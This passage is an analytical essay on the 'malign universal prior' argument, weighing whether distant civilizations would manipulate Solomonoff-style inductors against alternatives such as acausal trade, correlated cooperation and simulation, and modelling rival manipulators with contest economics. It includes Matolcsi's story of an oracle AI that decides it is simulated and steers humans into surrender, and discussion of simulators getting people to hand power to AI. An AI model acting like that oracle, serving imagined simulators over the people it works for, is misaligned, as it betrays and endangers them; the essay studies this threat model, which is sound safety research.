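All these calculations assume that the civilization can affect what its program prints. Cohen doubted this, picturing the program as a Turing machine with several tapes. The inhabitants' world is on the work tapes, which the machine reads and rewrites as it runs. The machine prints to a separate output tape that it never reads, so nothing printed there can affect what the inhabitants observe. They could do physics forever without learning how events in their world become printed bits.

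Cohen gave the example of a machine with 10 internal states, two work tapes, an input tape and a binary alphabet. At each step the machine is in one of 10 states and reads one of two symbols on each of the three tapes, which makes 80 possible situations. In each one, it might print 0, 1 or nothing. Even if the inhabitants knew everything else about the machine, there would be 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, all equally likely as far as they could tell. Picking out the right one takes about 127 bits. Cohen argued that intelligence doesn't help, because the inhabitants have no evidence about which rule is right. A conspicuous beacon would be no better a way to influence the output than anything else, since the parts of the machine that matter most to the inhabitants' physics needn't have any special role in printing.

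Cohen asked whether every action available to the inhabitants has the same expected value. In Cohen's example, they value a 1 as the next printed bit at 100 and a 0 at nothing. Cohen's reasoning was that for every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine prints a 0.

Christiano said no, because the civilization has worked out what data the users will already have seen, and wants to print those data followed by a 1. If the data are 0110, the civilization sends 01101, perhaps as a series of photons with one frequency for 0 and another for 1. If the output rule reads the frequencies the other way round, the program prints 10010, and the inductor discards it because the first bit disagrees with the users' data. The mistake can't produce 01100, the only result that would push the forecast the wrong way. Not knowing the code therefore halves the civilization's weight,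 but doesn't make its message as likely to backfire as to succeed. Christiano added that the same uncertainty also halves the weight of the intended model, which has to specify a code for its sensor.

This seems to answer the strongest version of Cohen's argument, provided that the civilization can find out the users' data.

Cohen had claimed that the inhabitants know nothing useful, but later conceded that they know one useful thing, which is that their output is probably simple to describe given their world. Writing a particular 1000-bit string somewhere therefore makes that string at least slightly more likely to be printed. Cohen still thought this gave them very limited and imprecise control, however clever they were.

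Christiano also replied that the civilization doesn't have to guess a single rule. It can use many channels at once and ignore the ones it can't control, even though these are the great majority. Its influence depends on how the total weight of the channels it controls compares with the weight of the one that reads the users' sensor.

Christiano thought this comparison favored the civilization by a huge margin. In a universe that ran on the Game of Life, a camera's recording would be a pattern of a vast number of cells on a moving hard drive, and a program would need a lot of extra code to read it. A program could much more easily read one cell over consecutive ticks, and a civilization could arrange its message that way. He challenged Cohen to describe any rule for reading the camera that didn't have a simpler counterpart the civilization could control. The main counterargument he saw was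 that the camera comes earlier in history, in a world with fewer interesting things to choose between.

Cohen expected most simple programs to start printing long before life evolved. If so, a program that waits has to specify when to begin. Wyeth credits another researcher, Abram Demski, with a similar worry that specifying a very late time may take too many bits. Picking an arbitrary tick from the first 10⁴⁰ takes about 133 bits, enough to cancel any advantage discussed so far. A round number such as 10⁴⁰ takes far fewer, and a civilization could plan around times that are easy to specify. But it would have to share those times with everything else in its universe that a short program might read.

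Nobody has calculated the two weights, and Christiano and Cohen ended up with different estimates of them, which imply different values of *R* in the model. If Christiano is right, *R* is far above 1, and a civilization can win most of the prize by trying with only a small probability. If the controllable channels have only a thousandth of the weight of the users' sensor, choosing at random whether to try hardly helps. The civilization should do nothing unless the prize is worth more than 1000 times the full cost, and it should try for certain once the prize is worth 1002 times the full cost.

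## Compare manipulation with other uses of the same resources

In the model of returns, *C* stood for the value a civilization gives up by manipulating, which depends on the best other use of the same matter and computing power. The civilization could use all its resources at home, trade with distant civilizations, cooperate with civilizations that make decisions the way it does, or run ordinary simulations of the people it wants to influence. If one of these would return more than manipulation, then manipulating is a mistake even if its return is good.

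### Spending at home

One commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* thought that the best use of computing power is almost always to enact one's preferences directly. By the time a civilization can interfere with an inductor, the commenter argued, it has better options than a small chance of swaying some random world. If it values happy lives, for example, it can run them on its own computers and know how many it has produced, without having to theorize about beings in other universes.

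Xu's earlier reply about expected value and long lists of priorities also applies here. But the commenter is describing a typical unit of resources, while Xu is describing the last unit, which the civilization spends after it has done most of its list.

The difference can be large. Suppose that value at home grows with the square root of the resources spent there, and that the civilization has a trillion units. The total value is then a million, and the last unit adds only half a millionth. In a universe that has none of the good yet, the first unit would add 1, which is two million times as much. Even a one-in-a-million chance of adding that 1 would be worth more than the last unit at home. If value at home is instead proportional to resources, the last unit is worth as much as the first. The case for manipulation then depends entirely on how much it could gain, and the commenter's objection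 is much stronger.

However, diminishing returns at home also make trade attractive, so they don't favor manipulation in particular.

### Acausal trade

According to *Acausal trade*, a topic page on LessWrong, two agents can each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they can't communicate and neither has direct evidence that the other exists. The idea came out of debates about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

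In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines one civilization that values animal welfare and another that values beautiful paperclips. The animal lovers make some paperclips, and in return the paperclip lovers give some animals happy lives. If each side already has plenty of what it likes, both gain. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) points out that such a deal requires no trust, because each party can simulate the other's brain and see that the other will keep the deal.

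Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) describes the main technical difficulty with cooperation. Each party cooperates only if it predicts that the other will, which is a circularity like the one between a civilization and its forecaster. Critch thinks the parties can avoid this circularity by writing arguments about each other instead of running simulations, and cites Payor's Lemma, a short result in logic.

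Let *x* be the statement that both civilizations keep the bargain. Each civilization adopts the rule of keeping it if there is a proof of the claim "if there is a proof of *x*, then *x* is true". Each also knows that the other has adopted this rule. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. If *x* is true, the claim is true too, since any "if" statement with a true conclusion is true.
2. So anyone who had a proof of *x* could turn it into a proof of the claim.
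3. A proof of the claim would make both civilizations keep the bargain, because of the rule.
4. It follows that if there is a proof of *x*, then *x* is true. This is the claim itself, so there is now a proof of it.
5. Under the rule, both civilizations keep the bargain.

None of this requires an endless series of simulations. But a reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* doubted that logical proofs are the right model of acausal trade. Searching for proofs is intractable, and nobody knows how to extend the method far beyond toy programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer still expected this kind of cooperation to have some other mathematical justification.

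A trading partner must be able to model the civilization well enough to know that it will keep its side of a deal. Christiano's manipulators target people far less sophisticated than themselves, most of whom couldn't model them that well. So trade and manipulation compete for a civilization's resources but mostly involve different counterparts. A civilization could trade with its equals and manipulate everyone else, unless its trading partners objected.

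Critch also thinks a civilization shouldn't spend much time on one-to-one trades. It would do better to work out what the "acausal economy" as a whole values and produce that, because many other civilizations would then reward it at the same time.

### Cooperation through correlated decisions

*A sketch of acausal trade in practice* and some other writers treat acausal trade and cooperation between agents who think alike as the same thing. Oesterheld distinguishes them. When two agents reason in similar ways, each one's choice is evidence about the other's, so they don't need detailed models of each other.

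Oesterheld's main example is a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike about strange decision problems each receive a letter asking them to cooperate or defect. They can't communicate. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 people $2, and defecting gives the player $5. A player gets $5 more by defecting whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and only $5 if all defect. A player who expects the others to reach the same conclusion should therefore cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

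When Hofstadter ran a similar game with 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated. Some of the cooperators gave reasons unrelated to correlation, such as not wanting a magazine to print that they had defected. This matters because Christiano's evidence about what civilizations would do comes from our own, and most of these people didn't act on a correlation even in a game Hofstadter had designed to bring it out.

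Oesterheld argues that agents in a large universe, or in many universes, are in a similar position. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is little suffering left where you live. You could reduce it slightly more, for a gain of 1 by your own values, or do something worth 100 by the values of distant agents who also care about art and science. An art lover in a world full of both art and suffering has the opposite choice, between adding a little more art and doing much more good by your values. If the two of you think alike, your choosing to help her is evidence that she will choose to help you.

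The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Let *b*ᵤ be what an agent gains by serving its own values, and let *b* be what it could give the other agent instead. In a symmetrical case with two agents, cooperating is better under evidential decision theory if

$$b>\frac{b_u}{P(C\mid C)-P(C\mid D)}$$

where *P*(*C* | *C*) is the probability that the other agent cooperates if this one does, and *P*(*C* | *D*) is the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. If each agent is 80% likely to do what the other does, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The gift then has to be worth at least 5/3 of what the giver forgoes.

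Cooperation can be worthwhile even if the recipient can't return the favor. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people who can each give $5 to the next person or keep $2 for themselves, without knowing their place in the line. Nobody can repay the person who helped them, but anyone who cooperates can expect that the person before them probably did too. Oesterheld also describes Luca, who believes that nothing in a computable universe is conscious and so doesn't care what happens in one. Luca still has a reason to serve the values of the agents there if doing so takes few resources, because this makes it more likely that agents elsewhere are serving Luca's.

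This cooperation works only if the cooperators care about the state of the world, including parts they will never see, have values that others can work out and serve, and all end up better off from the exchange. A civilization that cares only about its own region has no reason to cooperate, just as it normally has no reason to manipulate an inductor.

One of Oesterheld's cases is a problem for both kinds of project. In a universe with complicated laws, a theory that many universes exist may be simpler than a theory that only this one does. In a universe as simple as the Game of Life, the reverse may be true, so its inhabitants may never believe in other universes. Oesterheld suspects this may really happen. If so, the civilizations best placed to manipulate an inductor have the least reason to think any inductor exists. In Christiano's story, the inhabitants avoid this mistake because they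 find the simplicity of their physics suspicious.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows how quickly doubt about the other agents can reduce the gains. There are two types of agent, each with different values, and each can spend resources on either type's values. In the symmetrical case with square-root returns, let *q* be the probability that an agent gives to any other agent being of the other type. The best compromise then improves on pure self-interest by

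$$\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^2}-1$$

This gain is 41% when *q* is one half, about 5% when *q* is a quarter, and only 0.6% when *q* is a tenth. Making *q* five times smaller makes the gain nearly 70 times smaller. The gain shrinks faster than *q* because the helpers are less likely to exist and would also give less, since they have the same doubts about the agents they would be helping. Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

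Manipulation avoids some of this problem. If the users have access to the true universal prior, a civilization's expected return falls only in proportion to its doubts about whether they exist. If the users only reason about the prior, they must also consider the civilization likely enough to matter, so both sides' doubts reduce the return, as they do with cooperation.

### Simulating the decision-makers

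A civilization could also influence distant decisions by simulating the people or machines that make them. Yudkowsky explains the basic method in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016). A distant superintelligence runs many copies of AIs similar to yours, so your AI can't tell whether it is one of them. How the superintelligence treats the copies then changes what your AI should expect to happen to itself. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi traces this family of ideas to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007.

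Matolcsi's story of the oracle and the alien war gives the fullest account of how this could go wrong. In it, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always honestly tries to predict the observable results of decisions. A neighboring alien civilization demands territory, and people ask the oracle about two options, going to war and giving in. For each, they ask how likely it is that the President will approve, in ten years, of how they handled the crisis.

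By any normal calculation, the humans would almost certainly win the war. The aliens' demands are unjust and excessive, so war looks like the better choice. But the oracle has been considering the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may live in a simulation. It concludes that it is probably in one of millions of simulations that take little compute to run and contain only an oracle and its observations.

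The oracle then considers why anyone would run such a simulation, and infers that a natural reason would be to influence real oracles that reason in exactly this way. Next it considers which civilizations are likely to exist and what they would want. Human values happen to be unusual and the aliens' values more common, so the simulators probably prefer the aliens. They would arrange for a simulated oracle to see the President disapprove after a war and approve after a surrender. The oracle therefore predicts that surrendering is more likely to win the President's approval.

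The humans hand over the territory. As the aliens enslave his family, a farmer from the border asks the oracle why it betrayed them. When it explains, he objects that he is probably real, because nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed outside the one sentence it has heard from him, but says that he doesn't.

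Matolcsi thinks simulators could use the same method on many other decisions, and that all of them would have an interest in getting people to hand power to an AI that works out what the likely simulators value and then serves those values. One commenter doubted that even a superintelligence could learn much about such values, since nearly any goal would give someone a reason to seek power. Matolcsi replied that the argument works even if the superintelligence learns only a little about them.

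In this story, the simulators need a large universe with plenty of computing power, but its laws can be as complicated as ours. Matolcsi says that if objections about output channels or the physics of the Game of Life defeat Christiano's version, the argument can rely instead on simulators in universes like ours who run more simulations.

The option of running simulations makes the general motive for influence more plausible, since many more civilizations could act on it. It also weakens the case for manipulating the universal prior, because even a civilization in a simple universe might influence more decisions by running simulations. Which method works better depends on how the target weighs the possibilities. If a civilization runs a million simulations for every real oracle, an oracle that gives real and simulated oracles equal weight will be almost certain that it is in a simulation.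 But under the universal prior, as Wyeth pointed out, the bits needed to pick out one simulation cancel this advantage. To influence an inductor, a civilization still needs a simple universe and a place in it that is easy to specify.

A civilization in a simple universe could use both methods at once by running its simulation in such a place. Matolcsi understands the original argument roughly this way, with simulators who may run just one simulation but give it a great deal of weight. The survey of other universes would serve both projects. But if most decision-makers count copies and only a few use anything like the universal prior, the civilization should put most of its effort into ordinary simulations.

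A simulated oracle has to think through the whole argument, so each run takes about as much computation as the real oracle's thinking, unless the simulators know a shortcut. A million runs take a million times as much, whereas a manipulator can work out a message once and broadcast it. But reproducing exact history is a serious problem for manipulators, and simulators may not need to do it. An oracle that reasons about its general kind of situation might be persuaded by a million plausible crises, even if none matches its own in every detail.

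A civilization could also run simulations without harming anybody. Oesterheld discusses Paul Almond's suggestion that civilizations simulate others and treat the inhabitants kindly, perhaps giving them an afterlife. Under evidential decision theory, doing this would be evidence that the civilization is itself in a kind simulation. This plan wouldn't require an inductor or a false forecast.

### How the options differ

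| Option | Must the other party agree? | Who gains? | Which decision theory? | Simple home universe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending at home | There is no other party | The civilization | Any | No |
| Acausal trade | Yes, and each must be able to predict it | Both | EDT, FDT or UDT | No |
| Correlated cooperation | No, but the cooperators' decisions must correlate | The cooperators as a group | EDT, FDT or UDT. CDT gives only a weaker version | No, and a simple home may hide the other cooperators |
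| Simulating decision-makers | No | The simulators. The users usually lose | EDT, FDT or UDT, if the users' beliefs follow the simulators' policy | No, but it should be large |
| Manipulation | No | The civilization. The users usually lose | EDT, FDT or UDT. CDT in the running and commitment cases | Yes, by the users' measure |

Oesterheld describes the weaker version of cooperation under CDT, in which a causal agent would commit now to cooperating with copies of itself that don't exist yet, because it can still affect them. If the world constantly splits into branches, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, there will be a great many such copies. This argument doesn't extend to strangers in other universes.

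### Whether trading civilizations would refrain

A civilization that can gain from trade and cooperation might put those gains at risk by manipulating strangers. Critch thinks that civilizations which reason about one another will arrive at shared norms, probably including respect for boundaries. Under such norms, a civilization should give true and helpful beliefs to anyone who opens their mind to it, and should get our consent in some form before filling our surroundings with copies of itself. Manipulation breaks the norm about beliefs whenever it uses a false forecast, and the norm about consent if the forecast gets the users to build copies of the manipulators.

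In a later post, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch asks which moral verdicts a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on if each tried to give the same answer as the others. Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* suggests that powerful civilizations or other beings may already have agreements that hold across the cosmos, and that a newcomer should approach them with humility. A young civilization that took this seriously would be reluctant to deceive people in other universes before it knew the rules.

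Oesterheld's theory gives civilizations a reason not to exploit weaker ones, even if no one has agreed to a rule against it. A civilization that exploits weaker ones has evidence that similar civilizations do the same, possibly to people or places it cares about. In one of Oesterheld's examples, advisers to the leader of a powerful civilization recommend destroying a newly discovered primitive civilization and taking its resources. Oesterheld thinks the leader has good reason to refuse if the two civilizations' decisions are strongly enough correlated. Secrecy doesn't help, because the evidence comes from the decision itself.

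Apart from the running and commitment cases, a civilization has a motive to manipulate only if it accepts acausal reasons. A civilization that accepts them must also take seriously the acausal reasons for cooperation, which could persuade it to leave the users alone. This argument would not apply to a causal civilization that had committed itself early to manipulation.

Cooperators might not refrain from manipulation if they know that nobody can do the same to them. In Oesterheld's line of givers, if the players know their positions, the first person has no predecessor who could give to them, and so has no reason to give. A civilization that discovers that its physics is about as simple as physics can be is in a similar position, because few others could outweigh it in anyone's prior. An updateless civilization might refrain anyway, since it would act on the policy it would have chosen before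 it knew its position, but one that follows evidential decision theory might not.

The users may also fall outside the group that cooperators protect. Oesterheld argues that superrational agents can safely exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate superrationally at all. If the users are strict causal reasoners, and so don't cooperate this way, deceiving them need not count as betraying a partner. Oesterheld warns against excluding anyone else, because agents who look for self-serving exceptions should expect others to do the same to them.

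Cooperation within a group also doesn't guarantee good treatment of outsiders. Treutlein shows that two cooperating players can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. A bloc of civilizations might trade fairly among themselves and manipulate everyone else for their joint benefit.

Finally, even if acausal norms exist, agents won't necessarily follow them. Critch notes that humans often treat one another badly despite having norms against it, and he doubts that AIs would automatically discover and follow acausal norms. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* adds that powerful agents have less to fear from others and so less reason to be nice. Humans might not be advanced enough for the norms to protect us, or others might already consider us defectors whom they may exploit because of how we treat animals.

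Civilizations could sometimes get what they want by offering the users an honest deal. Matolcsi wouldn't want to shut out all influence from simulators, and would welcome deals that gave humanity a fair share. But such a deal leaves part of the prize with the users, so a civilization that could easily take all of it would need some other reason to offer one. The users would also have to be able to tell a real offer from a trick.

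### A worked example

Suppose one unit of resources yields 1 if the civilization spends it at home. Spent on trade, it yields 3 if the partner reciprocates and nothing otherwise. Spent on manipulation, it yields 1,000,000 if the attempt succeeds and nothing otherwise. Let *r* be the probability of reciprocation and *m* the probability of success, and suppose the options don't affect one another. The expected yields are then 1, 3*r* and 1,000,000*m*.

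Trading is better than spending at home if *r* is above one third, and manipulation is better than spending at home if *m* is above one in a million. Manipulation is better than trading if *m* is above 3*r* in a million. If the chance of reciprocation is 60% (*r* = 0.6), trading yields 1.8 times as much as spending at home, so manipulation is better if its chance of success is above 1.8 in a million. Even if the partner is certain to reciprocate, the threshold is only 3 in a million. For correlated cooperation, *r* is the difference between the two conditional probabilities in Oesterheld's formula, so two agents who are 80% likely to act alike also have *r* = 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2).

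With a prize this large, the option of a good trade hardly changes the decision, since it raises the break-even probability by at most a factor of three, or less than 2 bits. Doubts about whether manipulation would work matter far more. If the civilization assigns a 1% chance to suitable users existing, 1% to their forecast following its choice, and 1% to its message getting through, the combined chance is one in a million. Manipulation would then have the same expected yield as using the resources at home, and a lower one than even a modestly reliable trade.

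The result changes if manipulation puts trade at risk. Suppose the civilization has a million units, *r* is 60%, and a single attempt to win the million takes one unit. Trading with everything yields 1.8 million. If the attempt would end all its trade, the civilization gets 999,999 from spending the remaining units at home, plus a million times *m*. It should make the attempt only if *m* is above 80%, compared with 1.8 in a million when trade wasn't at risk.

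If the civilization isn't sure that its partners would regard manipulation as a breach, let *q* be the probability that it loses its trade as a result. It should manipulate only if

$$m>0.8q+0.0000018$$

to a close approximation. If *q* is just 1%, the chance of success must be above 0.8%, more than 4000 times what it would need without the risk. This is a problem for Xu's picture of manipulation as a minor item far down a long list. The attempt may use only a millionth of the civilization's resources, but the possible penalty applies to everything it does with the rest.

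The penalty could also be much smaller. Partners might cut back their trade only slightly, or might not care about the users at all. With correlated cooperation, the civilization may lose only what similar civilizations take by manipulating people it cares about. If it cares about few of their targets and none of them can target its own universe, *q* could be close to zero, and a chance of about two in a million would again be enough.

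## Allow for rival manipulators

The calculations so far consider only one civilization competing with the intended model. But if short programs contain one civilization with a reason to manipulate an inductor, they probably contain many, and the others may want the users to do something else.

Suppose the users ask which of many programs to run, and ten manipulators with equal weight each want a different one. If they far outweigh the intended model, they split control of the decision, and each holds about a tenth of the probability. If the users instead ask a yes-or-no question and five manipulators back each answer, each manipulator still holds about a tenth, but the two sides offset each other and the forecast stays near 50%.

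A civilization that spreads its messages over many targets loses the same weight whether or not it has rivals. If every civilization does this, the typical decision attracts fewer rivals. But civilizations favor the targets that matter most to them, so those that agree about which decisions are important will concentrate on the same ones.

### Whether opposing influences cancel

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers the objection that rival civilizations would cancel one another out. Their preferences are likely to differ, so on average as many should push a given decision one way as the other. Since they can work this out, they will expect to have little influence and won't try. If a few try anyway, their efforts should cancel out too.

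Manipulators still have a motive when the two sides are evenly balanced. If we ignore the intended model, 100 equal manipulators split 50 to 50 produce a forecast of 50%. If one backing "yes" gives up, the forecast falls to 49 out of 99, or about 49.5%. Shifting the forecast by half a percentage point may be worthwhile when the decision is very large, and all 100 have the same reason to stay in.

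The balance doesn't protect the users either. Suppose the true answer is "yes" and the intended model predicts it with certainty, but the manipulators have 1000 times as much weight. If the manipulators are evenly divided between "yes" and "no", the forecast is about 50%, so the users learn almost nothing.

Xu's main reply is that weight falls exponentially with program length, so for any given version of the prior, one simple universe may have most of the influence. This depends on how much shorter its program is than its rivals' programs. A 10-bit lead would make any single rival negligible. But if there were one civilization at each length, the simplest would have only half the total weight, and the others together could almost exactly balance it.

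Longer descriptions may also be more numerous. Suppose there is one civilization at the shortest length, two at the next, four at the one after that, and so on for ten lengths. That makes 1,023 civilizations, and the simplest has only a tenth of the total weight. If each backs "yes" or "no" at random, the 512 with the longest descriptions will nearly cancel out because there are so many, but the few with the shortest descriptions usually won't. The typical net push is about 14% of the total weight, enough to move the forecast about 7 points from 50%. Half of the variance in that push comes from the simplest civilization, so Xu's reply is partly right even without a large lead.

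Xu also considers whether civilizations that take over a target universe could use it to influence further inductors, and so take over more universes. In the limit, the simplest civilizations might have most of the influence over any fixed version of the prior. However, the universes they capture may have much longer descriptions than their own and so add little weight. Xu thinks the effect could be quite strong or nonexistent.

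Xu also replies that civilizations with different values care about different decisions, so very few may be both simple enough to matter and interested in the same decision. This is plausible for narrow decisions. If one civilization wants more music and another wants more crystals, only the first has a reason to influence which symphony the users record. But both would care about who controls the users' galaxy.

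In the extreme case, a last resort that Xu credits to Christiano, a desperate humanity uses the universal prior to construct the goals that will govern its entire future. Nearly every civilization that cares about other universes would have a stake in the result. Their interests might partly align. Like Matolcsi's simulators, they would all want people to hand over power, and would disagree only about how to divide what they gained.

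### The lottery among 100 rivals

Xu then assumes the worst case for the sake of argument, in which 100 universes with equal influence and different preferences compete over every decision. Each could exert influence with 1% probability, which would give it a hundredth of the resources on average. That may still be worth the effort if the resources are vast enough. Xu expects the civilizations to stick to this plan for the reasons that motivate functional decision theory.

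If the 100 draws are independent, there is a 37% chance that no civilization acts, a 37% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. Assuming that any one of them could easily outweigh the intended model, each civilization on average gets about 0.63% of the control and uses 1% of the resources that acting requires. If all 100 acted every time, each would get 1% of the control and use the full amount of resources.

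Each civilization has a strong incentive to cheat, because if it always acted while the other 99 each kept to a 1% chance of acting, it would get about 63% of the control. Xu's answer requires the civilizations to reason so similarly that none can expect to cheat alone.

The civilizations also need to base their lottery on a calculation that comes out the same way in every history, such as a distant digit of pi. *M*(*x*) includes every outcome of a chance event, so if each civilization tosses a coin in its own universe, all 100 stay in the sum at a hundredth of their former weight and still pull against one another. This saves resources but doesn't reduce the cancellation. If they all knew the list of participants, they could use the same digits of pi to choose exactly one winner for each decision, which would raise everyone's average from 0.63% to 1%.

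### Whether scarce influence keeps civilizations out

One critic told Christiano that a civilization would gain only "a pretty measly influence over our beliefs" from all this work, because so many other civilizations in equally simple universes would have opposing values.

Christiano replied that this doesn't work as a counterargument. If the prior is free of manipulators, the original argument applies and a civilization can gain a lot of influence. If manipulators have made influence scarce, the critic has conceded that the prior is malign. Christiano agreed that competition limits manipulation, since returns drop as more civilizations join in, but he thought they would keep joining until manipulators held a large majority of the probability.

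A simple model, which is an illustration and not part of Christiano's reply, shows when this is true. Suppose that any civilization can buy weight in the inductor's calculation at a cost of *c* per unit, and that full control of the decision is worth *V* to whoever has it. The intended model has weight *w*, and the total weight of all the hypotheses, including the intended model, is *W*. One more unit of weight brings a share of about 1/*W*, so it is worth buying as long as

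$$\frac{V}{W}>c$$

Entry stops when the total reaches *V*/*c*. The intended model still has weight *w*, so the manipulators' share is

$$1-\frac{cw}{V}$$

The product *cw* is the amount of resources needed to match the intended model. If it is a hundredth of the stake, manipulators end up with 99% of the probability. If it is half the stake, they end up with 50%, and if it equals or exceeds the stake, nobody enters.

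Christiano's reply therefore overlooks the possibility that the prior is free of manipulators because influencing it takes too many resources, in which case their absence wouldn't attract anyone. His conclusion holds only if civilizations can match the intended model using far fewer resources than the influence is worth to them. That depends on the weight of the output channels they can control, which he and Cohen estimated differently.

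The model also assumes the entrants want different things. If they all want the same outcome, each benefits from what the others spend and has less reason to spend anything itself. Their total weight then rises only to the level one of them would have chosen alone, as in the earlier single-manipulator model.

| Cost of matching the intended model | Manipulators' share if they want different things | Share if they all want the same thing |
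|---|---|---|
| *V*/1000 | 99.9% | 97% |
| *V*/100 | 99% | 90% |
| *V*/10 | 90% | 68% |
| *V*/2 | 50% | 29% |
| *V* or more | 0 | 0 |

Competition makes the prior more thoroughly malign, but it leaves the manipulators with no net gain. In the first case, they jointly win control worth *V* − *cw* and spend resources worth the same amount to get it. Christiano was defending the claim that manipulators control the prior, which can be true whether or not they gain from it. But the gain matters to a civilization deciding whether to take part, and at the point where entry stops, it would do just as well by staying out.

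In practice, entry would probably stop sooner. The length of a universe's description limits how much weight a civilization there can gain, and there may not be enough simple universes to bring the total up to *V*/*c*. If there aren't, the civilizations in those that do exist would have a net gain.

### What the competition wastes

Economists have studied this kind of contest since the 1960s. Corchón's *The theory of contests* traces the field to Gordon Tullock's papers of 1967 and 1980 and to Anne Krueger's work on rent-seeking. Rent-seeking means spending resources to capture an existing prize, such as a monopoly licence, instead of producing something new. In the standard model, a contestant's chance of winning is its spending divided by the total spending of all contestants. For example, if two political parties compete only through advertising, a party that buys 60% of the advertising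 has a 60% chance of taking office.

The same formula describes manipulators whose weight is proportional to what they spend, if we ignore the intended model. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, gives the result for *n* identical contestants who choose at the same time. Each spends

$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,V$$

With ten rivals, each spends 0.09*V* to win a tenth of the stake and is left with 0.01*V*. None of them can do better by changing its own spending. If one raises its spending to 0.10*V* or cuts it to 0.08*V* while the others stay at 0.09*V*, its net gain falls slightly, to about 0.0099*V*. Together they spend 90% of the stake. If they could agree to share control, and reaching the agreement took no resources, each would have nearly 0.1*V*, about ten times what it gets by competing.

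The waste is smaller if extra spending buys less and less weight, as it does when a civilization has already taken the simplest output channels. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) states the general result for *k* contestants whose chances are proportional to their spending raised to a power τ. Each is left with

$$V\left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{k-1}{k^2}\,\tau\right)$$

or with nothing when the formula gives a negative number. For ten rivals, lowering τ from 1 to 1/2 raises the net gain from 0.01*V* to 0.055*V*. If τ is 2 or more, even two rivals waste the whole stake.

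The fraction of the prize that manipulators waste may also depend on the prize's size. It doesn't in the standard contest, where costs are linear, but *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that it grows in proportion to the prize when costs rise with the square of effort. If manipulators face costs like that, they will waste a larger fraction of the prize when competing over more important decisions.

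Each civilization also has to survey other universes before it can compete. Cornes and Hartley (2002) show in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* that fixed costs like this can use up most of what a small number of rivals would otherwise keep. Two equal contestants each win half the stake and spend a quarter of it, which leaves each with a quarter. If entering costs just under a quarter, both will still enter, and together they will use up nearly the whole stake. Four contestants spend 75% of the stake on the contest alone, and at least 91% when entry costs are included.

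All these rivals are equally strong. When they are unequal, the waste can be tiny. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the weight that each of two rivals gets per unit of spending. Cornes and Hartley find that together they spend a fraction

$$\frac{2a_1a_2}{(a_1+a_2)^2}$$

of the stake. For equal rivals this is one half. If one rival's universe is 10 bits simpler, so that it gets about 1000 times as much weight for the same outlay, the fraction is 0.2%, and the simpler civilization has 99.9% of the control.

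Weak rivals gain little from greater numbers. In Cornes and Hartley's model, a contestant drops out when the total weight reaches its own value of *V*/*c*, the same limit as in the entry model. If one strong civilization faces an endless supply of rivals whose weight costs 1000 times as much, it still has 99.9% of the control and spends only a thousandth of the stake. This supports Xu's reply about one simple universe dominating, provided there is such a gap in cost. If many civilizations share the lowest cost, they crowd out the weaker ones but waste nearly the whole stake competing with one another.

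Rivals may also be able to watch each other, since a civilization that simulates other universes may come across other manipulators. Hinnosaar shows that total spending rises when later contestants can see what earlier ones have spent, because the earlier ones spend more to discourage those who follow. Five contestants who move in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones spent, spend more in total than 24 who choose at the same time, and so waste over 95% of the stake. Fourteen contestants moving in turn spend more than 16,000 contestants choosing at the same time. Those who move earlier also get higher payoffs, so every contestant would like to move first.

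### Early bargains and compromise values

Christiano expected civilizations to avoid most of this waste. In his story, a civilization that finds it has a large structural advantage concludes that its main competitors are other manipulators. He thought it reasonably likely that these civilizations would make bargains early in their histories. They would then use only enough resources for manipulators as a group to dominate the inductor's probability. He also expected them to use their joint influence to serve compromise values. He acknowledged that his confidence in this kind of acausal coordination was a minority view.

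Suppose matching the intended model takes resources worth a thousandth of the stake, *V*. Ten equal civilizations acting as one would spend about 3% of the stake and hold about 97% of the probability. Each would net about 0.094*V*, compared with 0.01*V* from open competition. They would also stop working against each other, since all ten would send the same message.

A bargain could also defeat Xu's proposed defense of making the users' version of the prior hard to predict. A coalition could include members favored by different versions, so whichever version the users chose, some member would be in a strong position to promote the values the coalition had agreed on.

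Users might benefit from this. Xu writes that if the arguments for acausal trade hold, the goals humanity would get from its last resort might include some fraction of human values. Humans would need something to offer the coalition, or some of its members would need to care about humans already.

The members have a strong incentive to cheat. If nine of the ten keep to the agreement, the tenth does best by raising its spending from 0.003*V* to 0.14*V*. It would then hold about 83% of the probability and be left with 0.69*V*, more than seven times what it would get by keeping to the agreement. Civilizations that expect their decisions to match will keep to it, but causal reasoners need some way to bind themselves.

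Outsiders are a separate problem, and they bring Christiano's two expectations into conflict. If civilizations readily enter whenever influence takes few resources, they will also enter when a coalition limits the resources it uses. Ten civilizations can't keep resource use low by agreement if an eleventh can gain weight just as efficiently and is free to join the contest. The coalition must either admit every serious rival, which shrinks each member's share, or rely on needing fewer resources than outsiders to gain the same weight. Members whose universes are 10 bits simpler than the outsiders' could keep them out by using resources worth about a thousandth of the stake.

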